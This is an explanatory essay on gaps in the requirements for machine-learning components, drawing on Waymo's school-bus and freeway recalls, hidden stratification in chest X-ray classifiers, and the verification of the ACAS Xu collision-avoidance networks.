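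Whether this counts as a specification insufficiency depends on which requirement the taxi is judged against. It failed to comply with traffic law, but it could have done so by following its designers' rules about priority vehicles. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer puts clearing the way above staying still for a school bus, which supports the view that the order of precedence in the software's rules had been missing or wrong. The prediction that a taxi was obstructing a bus that was loading children was an additional, performance insufficiency.

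A written duty such as "stop, and remain stopped" leaves many decisions to the engineers who turn it into software. They must decide how certain the car must be that the vehicle is a school bus with active signals, what to do if a truck hides the stop arm, which change in the signals ends the duty, and which other rules or people may override it. If any of these decisions is missing or wrong, the car can pass the bus even though every component works as designed. The car can also misread the lights, even when the engineers have made every decision correctly.

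An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the remedy, raised the question of who may override the duty to stop. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and an empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The taxi then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

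The agent's answer was wrong, but the design let the car proceed on that answer alone. If the requirement was to ask when unsure and follow the reply, the taxi met it. A stricter requirement would be for the car to stay stopped while its own cameras showed an extended stop arm, whatever the agent replied. It is unclear whether such a rule would have helped, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and its account does not include what the taxi's software had detected.

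### The recall query

Waymo reported that it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. By mid-December, its taxis had passed school buses in Austin at least three more times, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. The agency opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. It also intends to find out what caused the later incidents. The query was still open in mid-November.

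NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the remedy is weaker evidence against the update than it seems, because the period after the remedy was much longer. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before the remedy date. Roughly 35 school weeks passed between the remedy date and the query, allowing 15 weeks for holidays. At a constant weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the remedy even if it had done nothing. If the real share was 55%, for example, the weekly rate fell by about two-thirds. The real share is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that the total count is hidden. NHTSA's statement therefore establishes that the behaviour continued, but not that the update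 was useless.

Waymo responded in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although citations undercount incidents. The first event Waymo traced to the August release, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

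The recall appears to have addressed only one of several causes. Atlanta's count begins in May, months before the August release. Waymo's report says its engineers were analysing "increased rates" of passing school buses when they found the conflict, which implies that some cars had passed buses before the increase. Waymo linked 12 citations to the conflict, all between 25 September and 14 November. The same update contained other changes for school buses, which the report does not describe.

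### Closed freeways

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix drove past signs for a planned freeway ramp closure and entered a construction zone. Waymo taxis there did the same five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction lanes. A passenger whose taxi drove through a construction zone that month told CBS News that there were signs and lights and that the car sped up.

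Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo writes that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. If their requirements told them to obey ramp closures, this was a performance insufficiency. For the Bay Area, Waymo says that the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" that it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Wrong priority is the same type of gap as in the school-bus case. A car following a reasonable rule about avoiding hazards can still drive through a line of cones if nobody has specified which danger matters more.

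Waymo filed the first version of the report on 17 June and amended it on 2 July to describe the changes in more detail. It updated all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June. The new software is meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it detects that it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to give remote staff more scope to help a car that has entered one. These operational changes address the Phoenix cases without relying on the car to read a sign. Waymo had stopped freeway driving after the May incidents and began to resume it on 25 June, according to the amended report, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* places the return in July.

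On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another taxi tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

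The Burlingame incident closely resembles the ones that led to the recall, so either the remedy did not work as intended or it did not cover that closure. Waymo's report also describes a better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. That description would not cover patrol cars slowing traffic on an open freeway, even though a car needs to behave in much the same way in both places.

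### What recalls repair

| | School buses | Floodwater | Freeway construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in Waymo's report | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Limits on where or when cars drive | None reported | 20 April 2026 | After meetings that began on 20 April; again from 19 May 2026 |
| Software update | 5 to 17 November 2025 | No final remedy announced | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
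| Decision to recall | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Later events | More buses passed; query opened 6 November 2026 | Cars entered flooded streets in May 2026 | New incursion on 5 November 2026; California ban on 11 November |

A recall starts from events on the road, so it can reveal a gap that nobody put on a list of hazards. Once engineers have a repair, it can reach thousands of cars within days. That speed matters because a shared gap affects the whole fleet. Seven taxis made the same sort of mistake in the Bay Area on one day, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones does not pass the mistake on to other drivers.

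The written report is useful even when the repair comes first. Waymo finished its school-bus update more than three weeks before it filed the recall, so the filing did not speed up the repair. But it described the defect and recorded a date by which the defect should have been gone, so NHTSA could compare later incidents with that date.

The school-bus case also shows how little a completed recall can establish. Waymo's engineers identified a conflict between two rules, wrote a change, and released it after what the company calls "successful validation", which the report does not describe. If the tests focused on the conflict, they could have succeeded even though the taxis could still pass a bus in other ways. In the January incident, the taxi drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer, and correcting which rule took precedence would not have prevented that.

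Someone has to notice the remaining causes. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and the district had a strong reason to review the footage. Few other road users can document a car's mistakes so systematically. If a car comes too close to a cyclist, for example, the only record may be in the company's own data.

People also remain exposed while engineers look for the cause. Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the San Antonio flood and the Bay Area incidents, but its school-bus report lists no comparable restriction. Austin's school district asked the company to stop driving when children were being picked up and dropped off, and repeated the request in January. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that Waymo should suspend operations around school buses. Waymo would have lost some rides, but it could have done this before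 it understood the defect. California has imposed such a limit by banning Waymo from freeways. In June, Waymo put its cars back on freeways after deploying its own remedy, but now it must convince the DMV before it can return.

### Why a good average is not enough

Waymo defends its safety mainly by comparing its cars with human drivers. In December 2025, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. NPR noted that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that its cars are safer. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. The Los Angeles Times also analysed federal data and found a falling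 crash rate per million miles (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

These figures may well be right, and they matter for deciding whether the cars should be on the road. But they measure crashes, and a car that illegally passes a school bus usually does not crash. A fleet could illegally pass every school bus it met and keep an excellent crash record until one of its cars hit a child. None of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to its defect involved a collision, so all 12 could occur without changing the crash statistics.

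Counting violations per mile would not solve the problem, because a taxi rarely meets a stopped school bus. At two million miles a week, the 12 citations correspond to about one in every 1.2 million miles. The relevant measure is how often a car that meets a stopped bus passes it illegally, but Waymo's report does not give the number of encounters. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the report does not include that rate either. Even a rate well below the human one would not show whether the remaining violations came from imperfect perception or from a missing rule. A crash rate also excludes situations that the fleet has not yet met, and their frequency has to be estimated by other means.

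## Chest X-ray classifiers: when the requirement is an average and the data set fills in the rest

Developers of medical-image classifiers often rely on the average score on a set of test images, much as a crash rate averages over every mile a fleet drives. If nobody writes a more detailed requirement, the training images and their labels determine whatever the score doesn't specify, such as which features of an image may count as evidence. Two studies from 2019 and 2020 showed how this can go wrong. Their models are old, so the error rates don't show how current products perform, but researchers were still working on the same problems in 2026.

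### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

An untreated pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can be fatal. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that other researchers had trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image had labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, but none for a drain.

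A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. A radiologist then labelled the test images for drains so that the researchers could score the model separately on images with and without them. They used the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

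| | All pneumothorax cases | With a chest drain | Without a chest drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the test set | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Share of positive results that were correct | Not reported | 90% | 60% |

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same images of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would have been 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. They report 0.87, so the three figures cannot all rest on the same comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference. The last row of the table also depends partly on how common pneumothorax is in each group. But the radiologist's review of the missed cases supports the direction of the gap in the scores.

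Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains distinct groups that the labels do not separate, and a good score on the large groups can hide a poor score on a small one. In this case the large group was also the less important one, because patients with a drain are already receiving treatment and detecting the collapsed lung adds little.

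Suppose a hospital requires a model to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs overall. With the mix of patients in the table, a model that found every treated case but only half of the untreated ones would score 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90% and pass. If the hospital then used the model to decide which X-rays radiologists read first, half of the untreated patients could end up at the back of the queue.

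The model would have met its requirement and still contributed to harm, so this is a specification insufficiency. If the hospital had required 90% for untreated patients specifically, the same model would have failed to meet the requirement, and the problem would have been a performance insufficiency.

Hidden groups can exist without a misleading object such as a drain. A model for finding hip fractures detected 98.1% of them overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which were relatively rare, and 90.0% of subtle fractures. Not every weak group puts patients at risk. A model trained to separate normal from abnormal limb X-rays in the MURA data set had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The researchers thought this gap was unlikely to matter clinically because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. If so, a requirement that ignored the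 gap might be adequate.

### Equal scores from models that behave differently

The drain study tested one finished model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what happens when engineers train the same model several times. A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model. It normally ends with a test on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were left out of training. The researchers call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores.

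In their notation, R(f) is the average error of a model f on data from the training source, and F* is the set of models whose error is close to the lowest possible. A pipeline that aims only for a low R(f) returns some member of F*. Which member it returns depends on arbitrary details of training, and the members may behave differently on other data.

One experiment used photographs of the retina to predict diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The researchers took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on retinal images from the United States and India. They did this ten times, changing only the random initial values at the start of the second stage. They compared the ten models on 3,712 standard test images and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

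The models' AUCs varied more on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test. Because a small test set produces more variation by chance, the researchers checked whether its size could explain the difference. Their test gave z = 2.47 and a one-sided p-value of 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation, at least for this camera and these ten models. They also compared two of the models on how well their predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease. The two models were nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the unfamiliar one.

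Those statistics show that the variation was real, but not how large it was. A bigger experiment on ordinary photographs gives a better idea of how large it can be. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, again changing only the random starting point. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

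The drain problem has a different origin. Drains accompany pneumothorax in both the training and test images of CXR14, so a model that ignored them would probably score lower. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every copy of such a model would likely have the same defect, whereas the ten retinal models differed from each other.

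The distinction affects whether a stricter requirement would lower the held-out score. In the underspecified case, engineers may be able to require good results on a new camera without lowering that score, because some members of F* already achieve them. In the drain case, the safer model might have a lower average, so a developer who always releases the model with the highest average might reject it.

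Unlike specification insufficiency, underspecification is a property of a training pipeline rather than of the requirements. If a clinic required a minimum AUC on every type of camera it owns and tested each trained model against that requirement, it would reject the bad models even though the pipeline was still underspecified. Conversely, a pipeline that produced the same drain-dependent model every time would not be underspecified, but a requirement for good average performance would still be insufficient.

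The two problems coincide when the held-out score is the only requirement. D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down the behaviour expected of a model and checking it with stress tests, which are designed to expose violations. Their results also mean that evidence for one trained model does not automatically apply to its successor, so engineers who retrain on the same data with the same code may need to repeat the stress tests even if the average score has not changed.

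### Can the training data be the specification?

As the first section mentioned, the National Academies regard training data as an implicit specification. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, go further and treat the data as something engineers can review the way they review requirements.

In conventional safety-related software, high-level requirements describe what the software must do. Engineers break these down into low-level requirements, which specify how programmers should implement them, often with formulas or pseudo-code. Nobody can write low-level requirements for a trained model's behaviour. The training data take their place, along with the learning algorithm and the model's structure, so Banks and Ashmore regard the data as an abstract form of low-level requirements.

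Banks and Ashmore start from seven properties that low-level requirements must have under DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, and derive nine areas in which engineers need confidence in the data. The data should reflect the intent of the high-level requirement, contain no bias, be sufficient, have the correct form and meaning, cover faults as well as normal operation, be consistent, conform to standards, suit the computer that will run the model, and be verifiable. They present these areas as a minimum and do not claim that they are enough.

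Their example is a fictional drone whose neural network uses acceleration, height and airspeed to determine whether the drone has landed. Checking the data for consistency might reveal a very smooth landing on wet ground, where stray laser reflections give a false height and the accelerometers register almost nothing. The readings look like flight, but the example is labelled "landing". Training can't resolve this if the two situations produce the same readings, so the engineers may have to add a sensor. A check for sufficiency might show that nobody collected data in certain weather, in which case the operator could restrict flights until somebody does. Engineers could find both gaps by examining the data before training.

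In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. A training set contains a finite number of examples and may not represent the conditions of use. Even a representative set may contain too few dangerous situations, because these are often rare. A specification applies to a potentially infinite set of inputs. For example, "Report every adult in the lane" covers adults who appear in none of the training photographs, however many there are.

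They also argue that training does not count as verification. A trained model fits its examples because the algorithm adjusted it to fit them as well as the model and algorithm allow, so the fit is not independent evidence that the model is safe. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the methods in each category remained usable, even assuming engineers could understand the model's inner workings.

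The two sides are closer than this suggests. Banks and Ashmore keep a written high-level requirement above the data and accept that engineers may be unable to verify a trained model directly. Salay and Czarnecki also ask for requirements on the data set, alongside a partial specification that lists properties every acceptable output must have. Both sides would have engineers inspect the data but disagree about how much an inspection can establish.

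The drain study supports Salay and Czarnecki on this point. If the CXR14 images and labels were the whole specification, a model that used drains to recognise pneumothorax would not violate it, because the pattern is really in the data. Calling the pattern a mistake requires a purpose from outside the data, such as finding patients who still need treatment. Banks and Ashmore's first area, the intent of the high-level requirement, allows for such a purpose, but the requirement would have had to mention treatment. "Detect pneumothorax" would not have helped a reviewer much, because X-rays with drains are legitimate examples of pneumothorax.

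A second difficulty is that the data can be an incomplete specification. In the retinal experiment, ten models learned from the same images and performed similarly on the standard test, but diverged on images from a new camera. If the data had been a complete specification, they would have determined which of the ten was right about the new images.

Labels are not entirely stable either. Shahbeigi and Hawkins's *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. If every label is a small requirement, the experts changed an average of about 38 requirements each.

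In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) trace this kind of inconsistency to "concept evolution", changes in a person's idea of a category. They found that people labelled more consistently with tools that helped them define and refine the category as they worked.

The 81% figure comes from a small group and a different task, so it does not show how often radiologists would contradict themselves. But medical labels can be unreliable in other ways. In the MURA collection, the original labels marked as abnormal only 60% of the images in which a radiologist's later review found degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave out findings they consider unimportant. Better labels would help here, but they would not have prevented the drain problem. The labels for images with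 drains were already good, which is partly why the researchers had expected the model to do well on them.

### A requirement for every subgroup

The obvious repair is to replace the average with a separate requirement for each group of patients:

score(g) ≥ t(g) for every subgroup g in G

Here score(g) is the model's result on subgroup g, t(g) is the lowest acceptable result for that subgroup, and G is the list of subgroups. The thresholds can differ, since missing an untreated collapsed lung is worse than missing a treated one. This requirement would have exposed the drain problem if G had contained "pneumothorax without a drain". But the data set had no label for that group, and a radiologist found the problem only by studying the model's errors.

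Once someone has identified a subgroup, others can look for it. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), whose team included members from the medical-AI company Annalise.ai, checked a chest X-ray model for hidden stratification involving lines and tubes. It is harder to complete G before a model fails on a group that nobody listed.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find subgroups. In the first, experts write a fuller list of subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. If a professional body agreed on the list, results would be comparable between products. But the list can contain only subgroups the experts think of, and a new treatment that looks different on an X-ray can make it obsolete. In the second, an expert examines the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains. This requires no list, but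 the expert has to recognise a pattern, which is difficult if a dangerous condition appears only two or three times in the test set.

The third way is to let an algorithm sort the images into clusters by the model's internal representation of them, and then look for clusters with many errors. When the researchers tried this on the pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one. A person looking at those clusters might well have noticed the drains. On MURA the method hardly separated the known groups. Metal hardware, for example, appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

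*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes much the same limits. It calls splitting test data by recorded attributes standard practice, but notes that this cannot reveal failures caused by properties of the image signal that nobody recorded. It also identifies a problem with clustering. Training encourages a network to ignore variations irrelevant to the diagnosis, so its internal representation may not preserve the differences an investigator needs to see. Clustering may therefore be better at finding something the model relies on, such as a drain, than a subtle difference between X-ray machines.

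Training methods that protect weak groups face the same obstacle. Some minimise the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that such methods need to know the groups at least approximately, and that the important failures do not always match the information developers have about their images. It proposes a method, CAPRA, for finding relevant subgroups when that information is missing. Such a method could add candidates to G, but finding no new subgroups would not prove that G was complete.

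A long list also creates a statistical problem. The hip-fracture test contained 643 fractures, of which 38 were subtle. With only 38 cases, a measured detection rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 77% to 96%. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as sex, the presence of a drain or the type of machine, would produce 1,024 combinations, more than the number of fractures in the test. D'Amour and colleagues had this problem in a skin-condition study, where one skin type had only 109 images, too few for reliable conclusions. A requirement for a tiny subgroup may be right even if nobody can verify it yet.

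Regulators could decide which subgroups developers must test. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) describes subgroup evaluation as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. It recommends testing groups defined by medical characteristics, demographics and scanning equipment, which is possible only if the data set records those details.

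The FDA's more recent AI documents do not yet provide a binding list. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued in January 2025, is a draft of nonbinding recommendations, and the FDA has placed the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance agenda. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, but the paper sets no current regulatory expectations, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

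A developer who already knows of a subgroup can also narrow the intended use. A pneumothorax detector could be intended only for patients without a drain, which adds "no drain is visible" to the safety contract's assumptions. The developer would then have to report the 0.77, because treated patients would no longer raise the average. Untreated patients still differ in age, the size of the collapse and the X-ray machine used, so the new average could also hide poor performance on a smaller group.

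## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: when a complete reference exists

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its engineers had a table with an answer for every situation the system covers, whereas the developers of the chest X-ray models had no complete list of the patients on whom a model might fail. Researchers later trained neural networks to replace the table and could compare the networks' answers with it entry by entry. If it is possible to show that the requirements on an ML component have no gaps, it should be possible here.

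The networks are an early research prototype. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, note that the development of ACAS Xu itself had focused on the table. The faults researchers found in the networks are therefore not evidence of faults in a certified system.

### The table and its compressed copy

The table comes from a mathematical model of two aircraft. In the model, the situation changes with probabilities that depend on the action taken, and the model penalizes both collisions and disruptive alerts. A computer uses the model to calculate a score for each action in each situation.

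Julian, Lopez and colleagues describe the resulting table in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016). Seven quantities define a situation: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and left or right turns at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). The table has scores for all five in 120 million situations. For situations in between, the system can use the nearest entry.

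Every input therefore has a stated correct answer, unlike the images given to a pedestrian detector. The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities with an agreed meaning, and other equipment on the aircraft measures them.

Even after engineers had thinned the table by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the space. The usual measure of success, the average squared difference between the network's scores and the table's, does not measure whether the two pick the same advisory. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. A network trained to minimize the average squared difference kept the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. When the researchers more heavily penalized errors that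 could cause a swap, the figure rose to 90–94%.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of the table's entries, or about 2.4 million. Yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was lower with the network (1.27 in 10,000) than with the table (1.55 in 10,000), so departing from the table was not always a mistake. The researchers attribute the difference to the network varying smoothly between entries, whereas the table jumps from one to the next.

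The table itself often marked an encounter as clear and then issued another alert, so the researchers switched to an updated version. They also replaced the single network, which took 50 times as long as a table lookup, with 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. The first set of small networks resulted in 1.85 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the updated table.

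Part of the problem was that the system adjusts the raw scores during flight, for example to keep a strong turn from ending too early. Training had widened the gap between the best score and the next, so the adjustments changed the networks' advisories less often than the table's. A network could match the raw table's best advisory everywhere and still give a different one in flight. By the test from the first section, this was a specification insufficiency, because the researchers had asked for agreement with the wrong version of the policy. Training on the adjusted policy and fixing an abrupt jump in the scores brought the figure down to 1.45, about the same as the table's.

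### Proving a property for every input

Simulations cover a finite number of encounters, so a network could still fail in one that was not simulated. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that can prove a statement about every input in a given range, and used it to check ten properties of the networks. These networks give the best advisory the lowest score.

Property 3 covers an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not output "clear of conflict":

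1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

Here ρ is the distance in feet. θ is the direction of the intruder and ψ its heading, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading. v_own and v_int are the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second.

Property 8 applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The network must either continue with "weak left" or output "clear of conflict":

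0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 ⇒ "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score

Both properties are safety contracts, with the assumptions before the arrow and the guarantee after it.

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that fits the assumptions but violates the guarantee. Each network consists of weighted sums and 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. As an invented example with a single ReLU, let h = max(0, x − 2) and let the network's output be y = 3 − h. The property is that y is at least 1 for every x from 0 to 4. A counterexample would need y below 1, so h would have to be above 2. If the ReLU's input, x − 2, is zero or negative, h is 0, which is too small. If the input is positive, h equals x − 2, so x would have to be above 4, which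 is outside the range. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many values of x in the range, so the property holds.

With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to check separately. Fixing a combination makes the problem linear, and the standard simplex method can then determine whether any input satisfies all the constraints. Reluplex begins without fixing any ReLU and tries both states of a ReLU only after repeatedly failing to find consistent values for it. It also calculates upper and lower bounds for the units, which often show that a ReLU can only be on, or only off, for the inputs in question. Katz and colleagues often observed that after Reluplex had tried both states for about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined the states of all the others.

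Six of the ten properties held on every network tested, including property 3, which applied to 42 networks. Property 1, which limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, held on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on property 7. Property 8 failed, and the counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the table that had already appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

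Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but this time the fault was in the requirement. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they could rank "clear of conflict" last even with the intruder far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, a judgement no solver could have made for them.

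A solver cannot detect a miswritten property either. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a network violates property 2, which is more informative than a yes or no. But it describes the property as forbidding the network from ranking "clear of conflict" as the best advisory, whereas the original forbids only ranking it as the worst. When the intruder is distant and slow, "clear of conflict" is normally the sensible advice, so a network that satisfied this version would give worse advice.

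The proofs also depend on the solver's arithmetic. Reluplex rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee correct results. Some newer verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways to shorten such proofs, including proofs about the ACAS Xu networks.

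### From one decision to a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, which can come too late to prevent a near collision. Property 3, for example, assumes that the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. Researchers count a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation as a near mid-air collision. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, one will therefore occur even if the network satisfies property 3. Preventing it would have required the right advisories earlier, which property 3 does not cover.

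Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters, in which a network outputs an advisory every second, the aircraft turns, and the new positions become the next input. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

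The researchers worked backwards from the collision. They divided all near-collision situations into about 1.27 million groups and calculated where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier. They kept an earlier situation only if a network would have given the advisory that led from it to the collision, then repeated the process. If no earlier situation was left, that group was safe. If these steps led back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (about 10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, they had found a route from an ordinary starting point to a collision.

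To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed the collisions on the original networks without rounding. The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred without rounding.

In one of these encounters, the aircraft flies at 114 feet per second. An intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind on the left at 1,100 feet per second:

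| Seconds from start | Distance (feet) | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 61,462 to 55,528 | Clear of conflict |
| 7 to 53 | 54,540 to 8,639 | Weak right |
| 54 to 57 | 7,604 to 4,473 | Strong right |
| 58 to 59 | 3,418 to 2,359 | Weak right |
| 60 | 1,299 | Strong right |
| 61 | 254 | Near mid-air collision |

The starting positions and speeds imply that if the aircraft had flown straight on, the intruder would have crossed behind it and passed about 4,250 feet away. The first weak turn to the right was easy to reverse, but it slightly changed the next input, for which "weak right" again had the best score. The networks' tendency to repeat the previous advisory may have contributed. After almost 50 seconds of small turns, the aircraft was heading into the intruder's path, and by the end it had turned 88 degrees.

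All ten properties could have held, because none of them covers any of the 62 situations in this encounter. Property 3, for example, applies only if the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more. This would be a specification insufficiency if the ten properties were the whole specification. If the table were the specification, the diagnosis would depend on what the table advises in the same situations, which Bak and Tran's traces don't include because they cover only the networks.

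Other encounters show different gaps. In one, the aircraft began turning as soon as the intruder came within range, but it was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or an additional advisory, "do not turn". Both the range and the list of advisories are design decisions that a perfect copy of the table would reproduce. In another encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. There, the number for the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

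Random simulation would have been a slow way to find these cases. In 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000. When the vertical separation was shrinking, they found about one in 21 million. They also note that a system can reduce the total number of near collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened, as in the encounter above.

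### What "free of gaps" can mean here

The researchers tested three different claims, and each is an example of relative completeness:

| Claim | Result | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The network agrees with the table | The single network matched 98% of entries | The table is right, including its adjustments in flight and the aircraft model behind it |
| The network satisfies the listed properties | Six of ten held on every network tested | The list covers the dangerous situations, and each property is written correctly |
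| The two aircraft never come too close in the model | False for the original networks over the full range of speeds | The intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft obeys at once |

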